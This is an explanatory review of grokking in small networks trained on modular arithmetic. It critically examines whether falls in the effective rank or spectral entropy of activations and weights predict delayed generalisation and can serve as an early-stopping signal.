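# Does a drop in representation rank or entropy predict a jump in generalisation, and can it tell you when to stop training?

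## Delayed generalisation, effective rank and early stopping

Grokking is generalisation that arrives long after a neural network has fitted its training data. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps until it answers a set of training examples correctly. Normally, accuracy on unseen examples rises roughly alongside training accuracy. In a grokking run, training accuracy reaches 100% early, but accuracy on unseen examples stays poor for thousands more steps and then climbs to nearly 100%, often quickly. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the effect in *Grokking* after seeing it in small networks trained on arithmetic tables.

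Several research groups have since found that, around the time of the jump, the network's internal activity or its weights come to occupy fewer dimensions. If this narrowing reliably came before the jump, someone monitoring a run could use it to predict success, or could stop a run that showed no sign of narrowing. Studies disagree about whether it does. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people use words like "rank" and "entropy" for different quantities.

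### A run on addition modulo 97

Many of the experiments use the same toy problem, which is to add two whole numbers between 0 and 96 and find the remainder after dividing by 97, so that 60 + 50 gives 13. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible questions. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer, a very small relative of the networks behind language models, on 1,881 of these questions (20%) and kept the rest for testing. The network receives three symbols, *a*, *b* and an equals sign, and outputs the answer. The symbols have no numerical meaning at the start, so the network has to learn from the examples alone how 12 relates to 11.

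In one of these runs, the network memorised its training pairs within a few hundred steps, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed at about 1% for thousands more, roughly what guessing among the 97 possible answers would give. Test accuracy first passed 99% at step 12,300. Truong and colleagues repeated the run four times, changing only the seed, which fixes the random starting weights. Those networks passed 99% at steps 9,200, 11,300, 12,000 and 26,500.

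Other versions of the experiment also show a delay between memorisation and generalisation, but its length varies. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained a similar transformer on 30% of the pairs. All runs memorised their pairs by step 250, and 29 of 30 seeds went on to generalise, reaching 95% test accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, used a plain two-layer network without the transformer's attention mechanism. Four of their five seeds passed 99% at steps 22,000, 28,000, 34,000 and 212,000, and the fifth had not done so by the end of the 400,000-step budget. In their reference run, test accuracy plateaued at about 20%, rather than at chance level, before rising.

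Memorisation is quick and takes about the same time in every run, but the wait for generalisation is long and varies a lot, even between runs that differ only in their random seed. The wait also depends heavily on the amount of training data. On a related task, combining permutations of five objects, Power's group found that when about 25 to 30% of the data was used for training, removing one percentage point of data lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50%.

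The other strong influence is weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training. One proposed explanation of grokking, listed in the review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), is that a memorising solution competes with a generalising one, and regularisation such as weight decay helps settle which wins. Once the network gets the training answers right, the training error changes the weights only slightly, but weight decay keeps shrinking them, which favours whichever solution fits the data with smaller weights. When Manir and Rupa trained transformers with a weight decay of 0.01, none of three seeds generalised within 400,000 steps. At 0.1 all three generalised after a mean delay of about 203,000 steps, and at 0.5 the mean delay was about 35,000. Too much decay also does harm, and their plain networks could not fit even the training data at double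 their best setting.

Grokking can occur without weight decay. Mehendale and Chopra trained a plain network with a squared-error loss and no weight decay, and it generalised at about step 12,700. The best-known run of Power and colleagues used none either. However, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) reports no grokking without regularisation in a one-layer transformer. Weight decay also acts directly on the weight matrices whose rank some studies measure, so it can lower that rank in a network that never generalises.

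There is good reason to expect a network that has found the rule to use fewer dimensions than one that has memorised the answers. Remainders wrap around like hours on a clock, and networks that solve this task tend to represent each number with a few waves that repeat around the circle. Each wave takes up two directions, a sine and a cosine. There is no obvious reason why a list of 1,881 memorised answers would be so compact. In a trained transformer, Manir and Rupa found 98.5% of the energy of the number vectors in five frequencies, which need at most ten directions. In two plain networks, the top five frequencies held only about 75%. These results don't show when the compact structure forms, which could be before the jump, during it, or over a long period afterwards.

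### Counting the dimensions in use

For each of N fixed inputs, the network's representation is the vector zᵢ of activations it computes at a chosen layer. If the layer has width d = 128, these representations form a cloud of N points in a 128-dimensional space. The cloud may extend equally in all 128 directions or lie almost entirely within a few of them. Del Giudice (2020) describes effective dimensionality as an equivalent number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance, so a cloud that scores 5 is spread over as many dimensions as a perfectly round five-dimensional one.

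The calculation starts from the representation covariance, a d × d matrix that records how the activations vary together around their mean z̄:

C = (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)(zᵢ − z̄)ᵀ

Its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the variances of the cloud along its principal directions. Dividing each one by their sum gives shares pₖ = λₖ / Σⱼ λⱼ that add up to one, and the usual measures follow from these:

- Spectral entropy: H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ
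- Normalised spectral entropy: H / log d, which runs from 0 (one direction holds all the variance) to 1 (all directions hold the same)
- Effective rank: exp(H)
- Participation ratio: (Σₖ λₖ)² / Σₖ λₖ², which equals 1 / Σₖ pₖ²

Some researchers also use the stable rank for weight matrices. It is Σₖ σₖ² / σ₁², where the σₖ are the matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches inputs along its principal directions.

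Roy and Vetterli introduced effective rank in *The Effective Rank* (2007) because ordinary rank fully counts any direction that is not exactly zero, however small. Two variables that are almost copies of each other have a covariance matrix of rank two, but its effective rank is only slightly above one, which is usually more informative. Effective rank always lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant leaves it unchanged, so weight decay does not change effective rank if it shrinks all the weights in proportion. Decay lowers it only when training maintains some directions while the others fade.

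If K eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, effective rank and participation ratio are both K. For uneven spectra, the participation ratio is smaller, as *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows with Jensen's inequality. The participation ratio squares each eigenvalue's share of the total, so weak directions contribute little.

The choice between eigenvalues and singular values makes a larger difference. Roy and Vetterli define effective rank using the singular values of a given matrix. For the covariance matrix, these are its eigenvalues, but for the matrix of centred activations, with one row per input, they are proportional to the square roots of those eigenvalues. Taking square roots evens out the spectrum, which raises the effective rank. *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) notes the same choice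 for rectangular matrices in general.

Suppose a four-dimensional representation has covariance eigenvalues 97, 1, 1 and 1. The corresponding singular values are proportional to 9.85, 1, 1 and 1.

| | From the eigenvalues | From the singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the largest direction | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Spectral entropy | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Normalised spectral entropy | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Effective rank | 1.18 | 2.2 |

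The participation ratio of the same cloud is 1.06, and the stable rank of the activation table is 1.03. Both columns describe the same network. The choice of formula also affects which changes show up during training. If the three small eigenvalues now shrink from 1 to 0.01 each, the total variance changes very little. The effective rank from the eigenvalues falls by 15%, from 1.18 to 1.00, while the effective rank from the singular values falls by nearly half, from 2.2 to about 1.2. A study using the singular values could therefore report a clear collapse where a study using the eigenvalues would report little change.

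*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) proposes a measure of the same name for judging image networks without labels. The measure is the effective rank of the matrix of representations, computed from its singular values. The formula does not subtract the mean first, so a large average activation can appear as an extra dominant direction.

Raising a network's width to the power of its normalised entropy gives an effective number of dimensions. Truong and colleagues report a threshold of 0.609 in networks of width 128. Since 128^0.609 is about 19, the representation at that threshold is as spread out as one that varies equally in 19 directions. At width 512, the same threshold would correspond to about 45 dimensions. The number of dimensions a normalised threshold represents therefore depends on the network's width.

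### Activations, embeddings and other weights

The second source of confusion is that the two studies measure different matrices. Truong and colleagues feed the network 512 fixed training pairs and take the covariance of the activations at the last layer before the output. Mehendale and Chopra measure weight matrices, which are the same for every input. One of these is the embedding matrix, where each row is the vector that initially represents one of the 97 numbers. In a one-layer transformer, the later matrices include those of the attention mechanism, the two in the block that processes its result, and the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activations into scores for the possible answers.

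The rank of a weight matrix and the rank of the representation can change separately. A weight matrix may have rank 100 while the activations that reach it vary along only ten directions, so the representation has a much lower rank. Truong and colleagues point out that a network can also reorganise its activations without a proportional change in the spectrum of any weight matrix. The scales differ too. The embedding matrix has 97 rows, so its rank cannot exceed 97 however wide the network is. The claim that "the rank falls before grokking" is therefore incomplete without the matrix and the formula used to compute its rank.

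Two other quantities are also called "entropy", but neither measures the number of dimensions the representations occupy. Attention entropy measures how evenly a transformer spreads its attention over the symbols in its input. With three input symbols, it cannot exceed log 3, or about 1.1. Output entropy measures how evenly the network spreads probability over its 97 possible answers. It falls on the training pairs as soon as the network has memorised them with high confidence, at the start of the plateau, when the representations can still fill dozens of directions.

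### Why ordinary early stopping fails here

Early stopping means ending a training run before its planned end. Usually, the person training the network measures the loss (a penalty for wrong or hesitant answers) on held-out validation examples at regular intervals, stops when it has not improved for a chosen number of checks, called the "patience", and keeps the best checkpoint so far. The reasoning is that a network whose validation loss has begun to rise is overfitting and will mostly get worse. This rule is imperfect even in ordinary training. *Don't stop me now* (2026) observes that the same criterion decides both when to stop and which checkpoint to keep, and that a criterion that picks well among finished checkpoints may still end the run too soon.

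Early stopping on validation loss fails badly on a grokking run. In the best-known example, from Power and colleagues, a transformer learned division modulo 97 from half of all possible pairs. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Validation loss rose from about step 100 until about step 100,000 before it fell, and validation accuracy took close to a million steps to catch up. With any normal patience setting, early stopping would have ended this run in its first few thousand steps and kept a checkpoint from around step 100, when the network had learned almost nothing.

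Watching validation accuracy instead does not help much, because it is flat during the plateau and gives little information about what will happen later. With a patience of 2,000 steps, the run that generalised at step 12,300 would probably have ended before step 3,000. A patience of 12,000 might have been long enough for that run, but not for the seed that needed 26,500 steps. In the plain networks of Manir and Rupa, a patience of 40,000 steps would have been more than enough for three seeds but would probably have stopped the one that generalised at step 212,000. A patience long enough for that seed would have used most of the budget on the seed that never generalised.

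Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, agree that grokking suggests early stopping may miss a better solution, but argue that grokking appears mainly on small algorithmic datasets and is not a practical concern in training frontier models. The ordinary early-stopping rule remains reasonable for most networks. For runs that do generalise late, *Grokking Explained* (2025) calls for new stopping criteria that estimate how likely late generalisation is.

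A falling rank is an obvious candidate for a stopping signal because it takes little compute to measure and needs no labelled validation examples. Truong and colleagues propose stopping soon after the entropy crosses its threshold and abandoning runs in which the entropy levels off without falling.

### What a usable signal would have to do

A drop in rank or entropy can be used to predict a jump in generalisation and decide when to stop training only if it comes before the jump and does not occur when no jump follows. The time between the drop and the jump must also be consistent enough to act on.

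Whether the drop comes before the jump depends on how each is dated. Mehendale and Chopra place the grokking onset at 95% test accuracy, Truong and colleagues at 99%. The jump is also not entirely sudden. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, test accuracy was already at about 16% some 3,000 steps before the onset. A drop in the middle of that climb comes "before grokking" by either definition, even though anyone watching test accuracy would already have seen it rising. The drop itself can be dated by its start or its steepest point, which can fall on opposite sides of the onset.

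Testing whether the signal gives false alarms requires negative controls, which are runs that fit their training data but never generalise. Researchers can produce them by setting the weight decay too low, or by shuffling the answers so that there is no rule to find. Without these runs, if every network in a study eventually generalises, any quantity that drifts downwards during training will have fallen before every jump, whether or not it is related to generalisation. Representations may also narrow for reasons unrelated to the jump, as in neural collapse, where the last-layer representations of each class gather around one point late in training.

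Whether the lead is regular enough to be useful depends on how much it varies compared with the spread of the onsets. If the drop came 1,000 steps before the jump, give or take 100, it would be very useful in runs whose onsets range from 9,200 to 26,500 steps. If the lead varied between 500 and 15,000 steps, the drop would indicate little more than that the jump had not happened yet. The rule also has to be fixed before the run starts, since a threshold chosen from the values at which finished runs generalised will naturally fit those runs. Abandoning a run because no drop has come is the riskier use, because it requires knowing how late a drop can still come, and in one slow seed it can come after a cutoff that looked safe for all the others.

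## A spectral-entropy threshold in small transformers

Truong and colleagues make the most direct claim that a signal precedes the jump. They report that the normalised spectral entropy of a small transformer's activations fell below 0.609 in all ten of their runs, on average 1,020 steps before test accuracy reached 99%. They also fit a formula to forecast when the jump will come, and report that disturbing the activations delayed the jump. The paper appeared in April 2026. All figures here come from the full text of its second version, because the abstract on its listing page differs.

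### Ten runs on addition

The main experiment uses the addition task and the one-layer transformer from the opening example, with a weight decay of 1.0 and a limit of 50,000 steps. Every 200 steps, Truong and colleagues computed the entropy from the same 512 training questions. Each check takes about 8 milliseconds, less than 0.05% of the training time. Using test questions instead hardly changes the result. In a separate set of ten runs, the average entropy curves for training and test questions never differed by more than 0.02.

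Across the runs, the overall size of the network's weights (the norm) grew quickly and the entropy stayed high while the network memorised its training pairs. Then the norm levelled off and the entropy began to fall. Truong and colleagues found only a weak correlation of −0.248 between norm and entropy, and they conclude that entropy carries information that the norm does not. They may be right, but the correlation is poor evidence for this. If the norm and entropy change at different times, their linear correlation will be weak even if growth in the norm always causes the entropy to fall.

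On average, the entropy signal came at step 13,340 and the jump at step 14,360, a short lead of about five checks, or 7% of the average run. The signal came first in all ten runs, and the paper gives a 95% interval of 69.2% to 100% for how often it does so. A signal that comes too late in about 31% of runs could have produced the same result, since it would still come first in all ten about one time in forty (0.692¹⁰ ≈ 0.025).

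### Where 0.609 comes from

Truong and colleagues set the threshold by averaging, across runs, each network's entropy at the first check where test accuracy reached 99%. The values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, equivalent to 17 to 24 equally used directions at width 128. The threshold of 0.609 is therefore the typical entropy of a network that has just generalised, and there is no reason to expect a network to reach it before then.

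Some networks must in fact reach it later. Suppose that around the onset the entropy falls by s per step, and that run i has entropy hᵢ when it passes 99%. The number of steps by which it crosses the threshold h* ahead of the onset is then

leadᵢ = (h* − hᵢ) / s

If a run's entropy is falling steadily but is still above h* when the run generalises, it crosses the threshold only afterwards, so the lead is negative. Because h* is the average of the hᵢ, the leads average exactly zero if entropy falls at the same steady rate in every run. Different rates would shift the average, but any run that generalises above h* would still have a negative lead.

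In Truong and colleagues' own five-seed replication, a monitor set to trigger at an entropy of 0.609 would apparently have been late in three of the five runs. Those three networks had entropies of 0.617, 0.621 and 0.654 at the onset of generalisation. According to the paper's power-law fit to the decline, they would have reached 0.609 roughly 100, 200 and 1,500 steps later. The monitor could have triggered in time only if the entropy had dipped below 0.609 and risen again before the onset, but Truong and colleagues describe the fall as monotone.

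The ten-out-of-ten result comes from another rule, which does not use 0.609 and fires when the entropy falls by more than 0.05 within a short window. The runs therefore support the claim that entropy is already falling quickly before test accuracy reaches 99%, but not the claim that it crosses 0.609 beforehand. The paper nevertheless attributes both the ten-out-of-ten result and the 1,020-step figure to the threshold. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) later repeats the threshold version, listing it as a proposal that entropy crosses about 0.61 before generalisation.

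A higher threshold might work better. All ten networks had an entropy below 0.66 at the onset of generalisation, so if their entropy fell steadily, they all crossed 0.66 before then. But this number comes from finished runs, and only new runs could show how early networks cross it and whether they always do so before generalising. The published 95% interval for the threshold, 0.595 to 0.624, describes only the uncertainty in the average. With ten runs, that width implies a standard deviation of about 0.02 between runs, so a new network could easily generalise at 0.57 or 0.65.

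The threshold also depends on the 99% accuracy criterion. If entropy falls throughout the climb in accuracy, a 95% criterion would have given a higher threshold. Truong, the paper's first author, has since argued in *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) that measurements like this one, taken at the grokking step, may describe a temporary state because the quantity can still be changing.

Nobody knows how often the fast-fall rule raises false alarms, since all ten addition runs generalised. Truong and colleagues also describe a plain network whose entropy collapsed without any generalisation. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested another spectral measure that needed no labels. It gave a lead of 34,200 steps in validation, but in a confirmation test with the rules fixed in advance, it raised false alarms on fresh runs that could not generalise. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics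 for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) does report lead times and false alarms together, for runs that did and did not generalise.

### Other tasks

Truong and colleagues also trained five networks on each of three tasks, addition, multiplication and subtraction modulo 97. The average entropies at the onset were 0.605, 0.589 and 0.589. The rows for multiplication and subtraction in their table are identical. Independent runs are very unlikely to match in every figure, so one row may be a copying mistake, and the evidence across tasks is probably weaker than it appears.

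The three tasks are mathematically similar. Subtracting *b* modulo 97 is the same as adding 97 − *b*, and multiplying non-zero numbers modulo 97 has the same structure as adding modulo 96 when each number is replaced by its discrete logarithm. A large difference between the tasks in entropy at the onset would therefore be surprising.

Combining permutations of five objects, a task known as S₅ composition, is a better test. It has 120 possible answers, one for each permutation, and the order matters. For example, swapping two objects and then rotating all five generally gives a different arrangement from rotating first. All ten networks learned the task, but the fast-fall rule fired before the onset in only five runs. The networks' average entropy at the onset was 0.655, which at width 128 would mean about 24 directions, compared with 19 for addition.

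Truong and colleagues present this task as evidence that the mechanism extends beyond modular arithmetic, but their warning rule missed five of the ten jumps on it. With so few jumps, the 95% interval for the rule's success rate is wide, from 19% to 81%. They suggest that the threshold is higher here because there are more possible answers, but this is a guess, since they compare only two kinds of task.

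Anyone who used the addition threshold of 0.609 on S₅ would have waited too long on a typical run. The authors recommend estimating a new threshold for each task from three to five complete runs. That is reasonable for someone who plans to train many networks on the same task, but it doesn't help with a single expensive run.

### Forecasting the jump

Once the entropy is within 0.15 of the threshold, Truong and colleagues use it to estimate the number of steps left until the onset:

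ΔT = C₁ (H̃ − H̃*)^1.65 + C₂

Here H̃ is the current normalised entropy, H̃* is the threshold of 0.609, C₁ is 245,000 and C₂ is a constant offset. Ignoring C₂, the formula predicts about 10,700 steps to go when the entropy is 0.15 above the threshold, 5,500 when it is 0.10 above, 1,700 at 0.05 and 400 at 0.02. The formula is undefined below the threshold, because a negative number has no real 1.65th power.

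The formula explains only 54% of the variance in the time remaining before the jump (R² = 0.543), and the 95% prediction interval extends about 6,000 steps either way. When the formula predicts 5,500 steps, the jump could plausibly come anywhere from immediately to 11,500 steps later.

The theory behind the formula doesn't match it very well either. In an appendix, Truong and colleagues assume that entropy approaches the threshold at a speed proportional to the distance left, which they acknowledge is a heuristic. Under that assumption, the fall slows down and entropy gets ever closer to 0.609 without reaching it. But the power law has an exponent greater than 1, so its entropy falls faster as the jump approaches. It is safest to treat the formula as a curve fitted to the data.

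Truong and colleagues report forecast errors of 3 to 4%, measured one step before the onset, when there was almost nothing left to forecast. This is why the errors look much better than an interval of 6,000 steps would suggest. Even at that point, the formula was off by up to 4% of the average 14,360 steps, or nearly 600 steps. Guessing "at the next check" would have been off by at most 200 steps, or 1.4%. That guess would be useless at any earlier time, and we can't tell from an error measured at the end whether the formula was any better then.

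Howe similarly distinguishes forecasting from "nowcasting". In 30 small language models, a rule based on the training loss and a measurement of an internal component that forms earlier were equally good at ranking the runs by when a certain ability would appear (the rank correlation was 0.977 for both). But the median warning was 50 steps from the loss and 975 from the internal component.

Truong and colleagues report a much longer lead for their formula, averaging 12,370 steps, or 86% of the average run. They claim that monitoring could save the same share of training. But they count the lead from the moment when the forecast first came within 20% of the true date, which nobody watching the run could have recognised at the time. In an average run, that moment falls around step 2,000. If the entropy is still on its early plateau then, the formula gives the same remaining time at every check,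 so the predicted date moves 200 steps later every 200 steps. Such a forecast may well pass close to the true date at some point.

The paper compares entropy with other predictors, but elapsed training time is missing from the list. It is the obvious one to beat, because the remaining time shrinks by one with every step. A person who has already trained a few networks on the task can take their median onset as the forecast for the next one. The five onsets that Truong and colleagues list allow a small test of this, with each seed forecast from the other four:

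| Actual onset | Median of the other four | Error in steps | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,200 | 12,150 | 2,950 too late | 32% |
| 11,300 | 12,150 | 850 too late | 8% |
| 12,000 | 11,800 | 200 too early | 2% |
| 12,300 | 11,650 | 650 too early | 5% |
| 26,500 | 11,650 | 14,850 too early | 56% |

This forecast requires no measurement and is available before training starts. Three of the five errors are under 10%, and four are well within the entropy formula's 6,000-step interval, but the forecast fails completely on the slow seed.

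In a straight-line fit to every step of all five runs, elapsed time explains only 12% of the variance in the remaining time. Without the slow seed, it explains 89%. The 54% for entropy comes from a different set of points, so it is not directly comparable with these figures, and it is hard to judge until someone fits both predictors to the same runs.

Entropy would be most useful in runs where the median forecast fails. At step 12,000 of the slow run, the median forecast would have been that the jump was imminent. If entropy was still high then, it could have shown that the jump was a long way off, and someone could have planned around that. Comparing the slow run's entropy curve with the others would show whether this was the case, which can't be determined from an average error over ten runs.

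A lead measured in steps also may not carry over to other training settings. In Howe's language models, halving the learning rate made the gap between the signal and the ability 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size had a similar effect. The signal's relative timing stayed roughly constant, at about 84% of the steps needed for the ability to appear. If entropy behaves similarly, the lead of 1,020 steps applies only to the learning rate and batch size used to measure it.

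### Mixing the representations

To find out whether the fall in entropy helps to bring about the jump, Truong and colleagues tried to prevent it. During training, they took the representation zᵢ of each question in the batch and mixed in 10% of the representation of the next question:

z̃ᵢ = 0.9 zᵢ + 0.1 zᵢ₊₁

The network had to answer question *i* correctly from both the clean and the mixed version, and the training loss was the average of the losses on the two versions. With ten seeds, this delayed the onset by 5,020 steps on average (p = 0.044, one-sided test for a delay). The usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09, which most researchers would not call significant. Ten seeds are also few for a quantity that varies this much, since one seed that takes 26,500 steps instead of 12,000 raises its group's average by 1,450 steps.

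To test whether mixing delayed the jump only by changing the weight norm, the authors repeated the experiment with 30 seeds and rescaled the weights during training so that their norm followed the same course as in ordinary runs. Mixing still delayed the jump, by an average of 8,304 steps (p = 0.00005). This average covers only the 28 seeds that generalised. The other two had not generalised after 50,000 steps, so the true average delay is, if anything, longer.

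The mixed networks almost certainly generalised later, and a difference in norm does not explain the delay. It is much less clear that entropy explains it.

Mixing does not in itself raise the entropy. In a shuffled batch, each question is unrelated to the next, so mixing multiplies the covariance of the representations by 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 on average. All the eigenvalues shrink by the same factor, so their shares of the total stay the same, and so does the entropy. Truong and colleagues offer a proof that mixing cannot lower the entropy by much, but the proof does not show that mixing raises it. Any rise has to come from how the network adapts to the new loss.

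The new loss also requires the network to answer with enough margin to withstand a 10% admixture from an unrelated question. The loss therefore probably continues to influence the weights after memorisation, when weight decay would otherwise dominate. This alone could delay generalisation, whatever happens to the entropy.

The larger experiment also has a gap, because Truong and colleagues did not train networks with rescaled weights and no mixing. We therefore don't know how much of the 8,304 steps comes from the rescaling. The delay was 3,284 steps longer with rescaling than without it, which could be due to different seeds or to a harmful effect of the rescaling itself.

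Nearly all the mixed networks eventually generalised. If mixing prevented the collapse, as stated in the paper's abstract, then networks can generalise without one. The collapse may still be necessary if mixing only delayed it, but then the collapse and the jump both came later, as we would expect from anything that slows training.

Truong and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits, though not consistently. They call entropy collapse the "primary causal driver" of generalisation, but also write that they do not claim a fully causal relationship in the sense of Judea Pearl or Donald Rubin, who define a cause by what would happen if only that factor changed. They note that the smaller experiment's p-value is close to the significance threshold, and that other mechanisms probably contribute, since mixing delays grokking without eliminating it. They also could not design an experiment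 that cleanly separates the fall in entropy from the growth of the wave patterns these networks use to solve the task.

*Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* reports a different outcome from intervening on neural collapse, with models generalising equally well whether training encouraged or prevented it. This does not refute the claim about entropy, because neural collapse can leave entropy high. When collapse is complete, the points for the 97 possible answers spread evenly over 96 directions, which at width 128 gives a normalised entropy of about 0.94. A network that adds using a handful of waves has a much lower entropy.

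### Entropy and Fourier structure

Entropy most likely falls on modular addition because those waves need only a few directions. Truong and colleagues tested this in their five replication runs by tracking Fourier alignment, which measures how closely the representations follow such waves. During the collapse, alignment rose as entropy fell, with a median correlation of −0.82 (range across seeds −0.86 to −0.76).

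The seeds agree well, but the combined p-value, less than 10⁻¹⁶⁸, adds very little evidence. A p-value that small only makes sense if successive checks of the same run count as independent evidence, and they are nearly copies of each other. Besides, any two quantities that change steadily over the same stretch of training will correlate strongly. The step number would probably correlate about as well with either of them.

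Entropy has one practical advantage over Fourier alignment, since it can be computed without knowing which waves to look for. However, it measures only how many directions are in use, not whether they are the right ones. The correlation also doesn't show whether the waves form before the entropy falls. If they do, measuring them directly might give an earlier warning. Truong cites work by Sivasankar on modular addition in which a Fourier measure reached its final level 500 to 3,000 steps before the onset, with an average lead of about 1,700 steps. That is longer than the 1,020-step lead for entropy, although the two figures come from different experiments. Using such a measure also requires knowing in advance what structure the network will learn, which is unknown for most tasks.

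## Embedding rank that keeps falling after the network generalises

Researchers had linked compression to late generalisation well before the entropy-threshold study. Three reports from 2024 each describe a quantity that falls around the time of the jump in generalisation, but they rely on plots for the timing and do not measure a lead or a lag. In July 2026 Truong, the first author of the entropy-threshold study, measured the lag directly and found that the rank of a network's embedding matrix kept falling for 10,000 steps or more after the network had generalised.

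### The reports from 2024

Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024), in *Deep Grokking*, trained plain networks of up to 12 layers to recognise handwritten digits. They started with weights eight times the usual size and used a weak weight decay of 0.01, a combination that makes networks generalise late on this task. They measured each layer's numerical rank by counting the singular values of its activation covariance matrix above a tiny threshold set by the computer's arithmetic precision. Like ordinary rank, numerical rank can miss much of a decline that effective rank would show.

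When the 12-layer network had few training images, its test accuracy began to climb as the ranks of its layers began to fall. With 7,000 images, the ranks fell at the start of training, rose during a first surge in test accuracy, and fell again during a second. A monitor triggered by a fall in rank would have gone off either at the very start or only at the second surge. Deeper networks compressed more but generalised later. With 5,000 images, one layer of the 4-layer network ended with a rank below 300, out of a possible 400, compared with three layers of the 8-layer network and six of the 12-layer network.

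Fan and colleagues conclude that rank is a more promising indicator than the weight norm. Networks trained on different amounts of data generalised at different times and had different rank curves, but their norm curves were nearly identical. This is a good reason to prefer rank to the norm, but it doesn't show that rank changes before the network generalises.

*Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights* (Yunis, Patel and colleagues, 2024) looked at weight matrices instead of activations. They trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition and tracked the singular values of every matrix. Their "effective rank" plots show the spectral entropy divided by the matrix's ordinary rank, without taking the exponential of the entropy. Since entropy is the logarithm of effective rank, a fall from 14 directions to 7 lowers their curve as much as a fall from 50 to 25.

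With 30% of the data and a weight decay of 1.0, Yunis and colleagues found that validation loss fell abruptly exactly when the matrices became low rank. Without weight decay, the same amount of data produced neither generalisation nor low rank within the training budget. With 90% of the data and no weight decay, the network generalised and its matrices had low rank from early in training, although its weights were much larger than those of the network that generalised late. They caution that high-rank solutions might also generalise.

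*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) repeats the claim about timing and extends it to the weight matrices of the 12-layer digit network. The experiments used three seeds, but the main plot for the transformer shows only one, because the seeds generalised at different times and averaging them would blur the transition. A single curve can show that two events happen at about the same time, but not how far one typically leads or lags the other.

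DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured how far they could compress a network. They dropped weak singular directions from its weights, rounded the remaining numbers, and compressed the result with the file-compression program bzip2. They searched for the settings that gave the smallest file while changing the training loss by less than a fixed tolerance, and took that file's size as an upper bound on the network's complexity. On four arithmetic tasks modulo 113, complexity rose while the networks memorised and fell as they generalised. Networks without regularisation stayed complex and never generalised.

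When DeMoss and colleagues compressed the raw weights without the simplification step, the file size hardly changed during training, because most of it was random detail left over from the starting weights. Their main curves also come from networks trained with a penalty on spectral entropy, which itself pushed those networks towards lower rank.

There is a theoretical reason to expect simple networks to generalise. With probability at least 1 − δ, a network of complexity K trained on n examples satisfies

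expected error ≤ training error + √[(K + 2 log K + log(1/δ)) / 2n]

K is large for a network that stores its answers in a lookup table and small for one that has learned a short rule. When K is large, the bound gives no useful guarantee about performance on new examples. In practice, it was too loose to be informative for any of the networks DeMoss and colleagues trained. With about 2,550 training examples, the second term drops below 1 only if K is smaller than about 5,100, which means describing the whole network in less than a kilobyte.

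The bound also works in only one direction. Low complexity guarantees low error, but a network can have low error while its measured complexity is still high. The theory therefore allows a network to generalise first and discard leftover detail later.

### Rank at the jump and at the end of training

Truong tested for this by training far past the jump. The main experiments used a plain two-layer network on addition and multiplication modulo 59, with six seeds per setting and 200,000 steps per run. Truong tracked the effective rank of the embedding matrix, which is computed from the squared singular values and can be at most 59 because there are 59 numbers. The onset here is the first step at which median test accuracy reaches 90%.

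Truong varied the speed of generalisation by clamping the weight norm at a fixed value throughout training. For addition, the values ranged from 1.00 to 1.40 times the norm that an unclamped network reaches when it generalises. Networks with larger norms generally took longer to generalise.

Among the settings that generalised fully on addition, the effective rank fell from about 50 at the onset to about 7 at the end in the fastest, and from about 10 to about 4 in the slowest. In most settings, the effective rank at the onset was three to five times its final value.

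Two networks whose embeddings have similar effective ranks at the onset can finish training with very different ranks. With the norm at 1.00 times the reference, the effective rank was about 46 at the onset and 42 at the end of training. With the norm at 1.05 times the reference, it fell from about 48 to 12.

Both onset values are close to the effective rank of a 59 × 128 matrix of independent random numbers, which is about 47 by the same formula. The two networks thus reached 90% accuracy on unseen questions with embeddings about as spread out as random ones. Monitoring the embedding's rank for a fall would probably have given no warning of either jump.

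The network can generalise while the embedding's rank is still high because later layers can use only a small part of the embedding. If the useful waves occupy ten directions, later layers can learn to use those ten while the other directions still hold noise from the starting weights. The activations that matter for the answer may already be compact by then, so a high-rank embedding at the onset of generalisation is consistent with a fall in the entropy of last-layer activations.

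The network whose rank stayed at 42 levelled off near 99% test accuracy and never reached 100%, so Truong treats it as a case of incomplete generalisation and leaves it out of the timing statistics. That is sensible when measuring how long compression takes, since this network never compressed. But its test accuracy still rose to about 99% with hardly any fall in embedding rank, so it is a counterexample to the idea that the rank must fall before test accuracy can rise.

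### How long the embedding takes to settle

Truong counts the embedding as settled once its rank has completed 90% of the fall from its value at the onset to its final level. By this definition, the median lag was 18,000 steps for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, about as long as the networks had taken to generalise. Requiring 95% of the fall lengthens the lag to about 25,000 steps, and requiring only 80% shortens it to about 11,000. The lag stayed above 10,000 steps in every variation Truong tried.

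The definition also prevents the lag from being negative, because the search for the settling point starts at the onset of generalisation. The lag therefore covers only the fall in rank that remains after the onset. A network that had completed nearly all of its compression before generalising could still have a lag of thousands of steps if its rank kept declining slowly.

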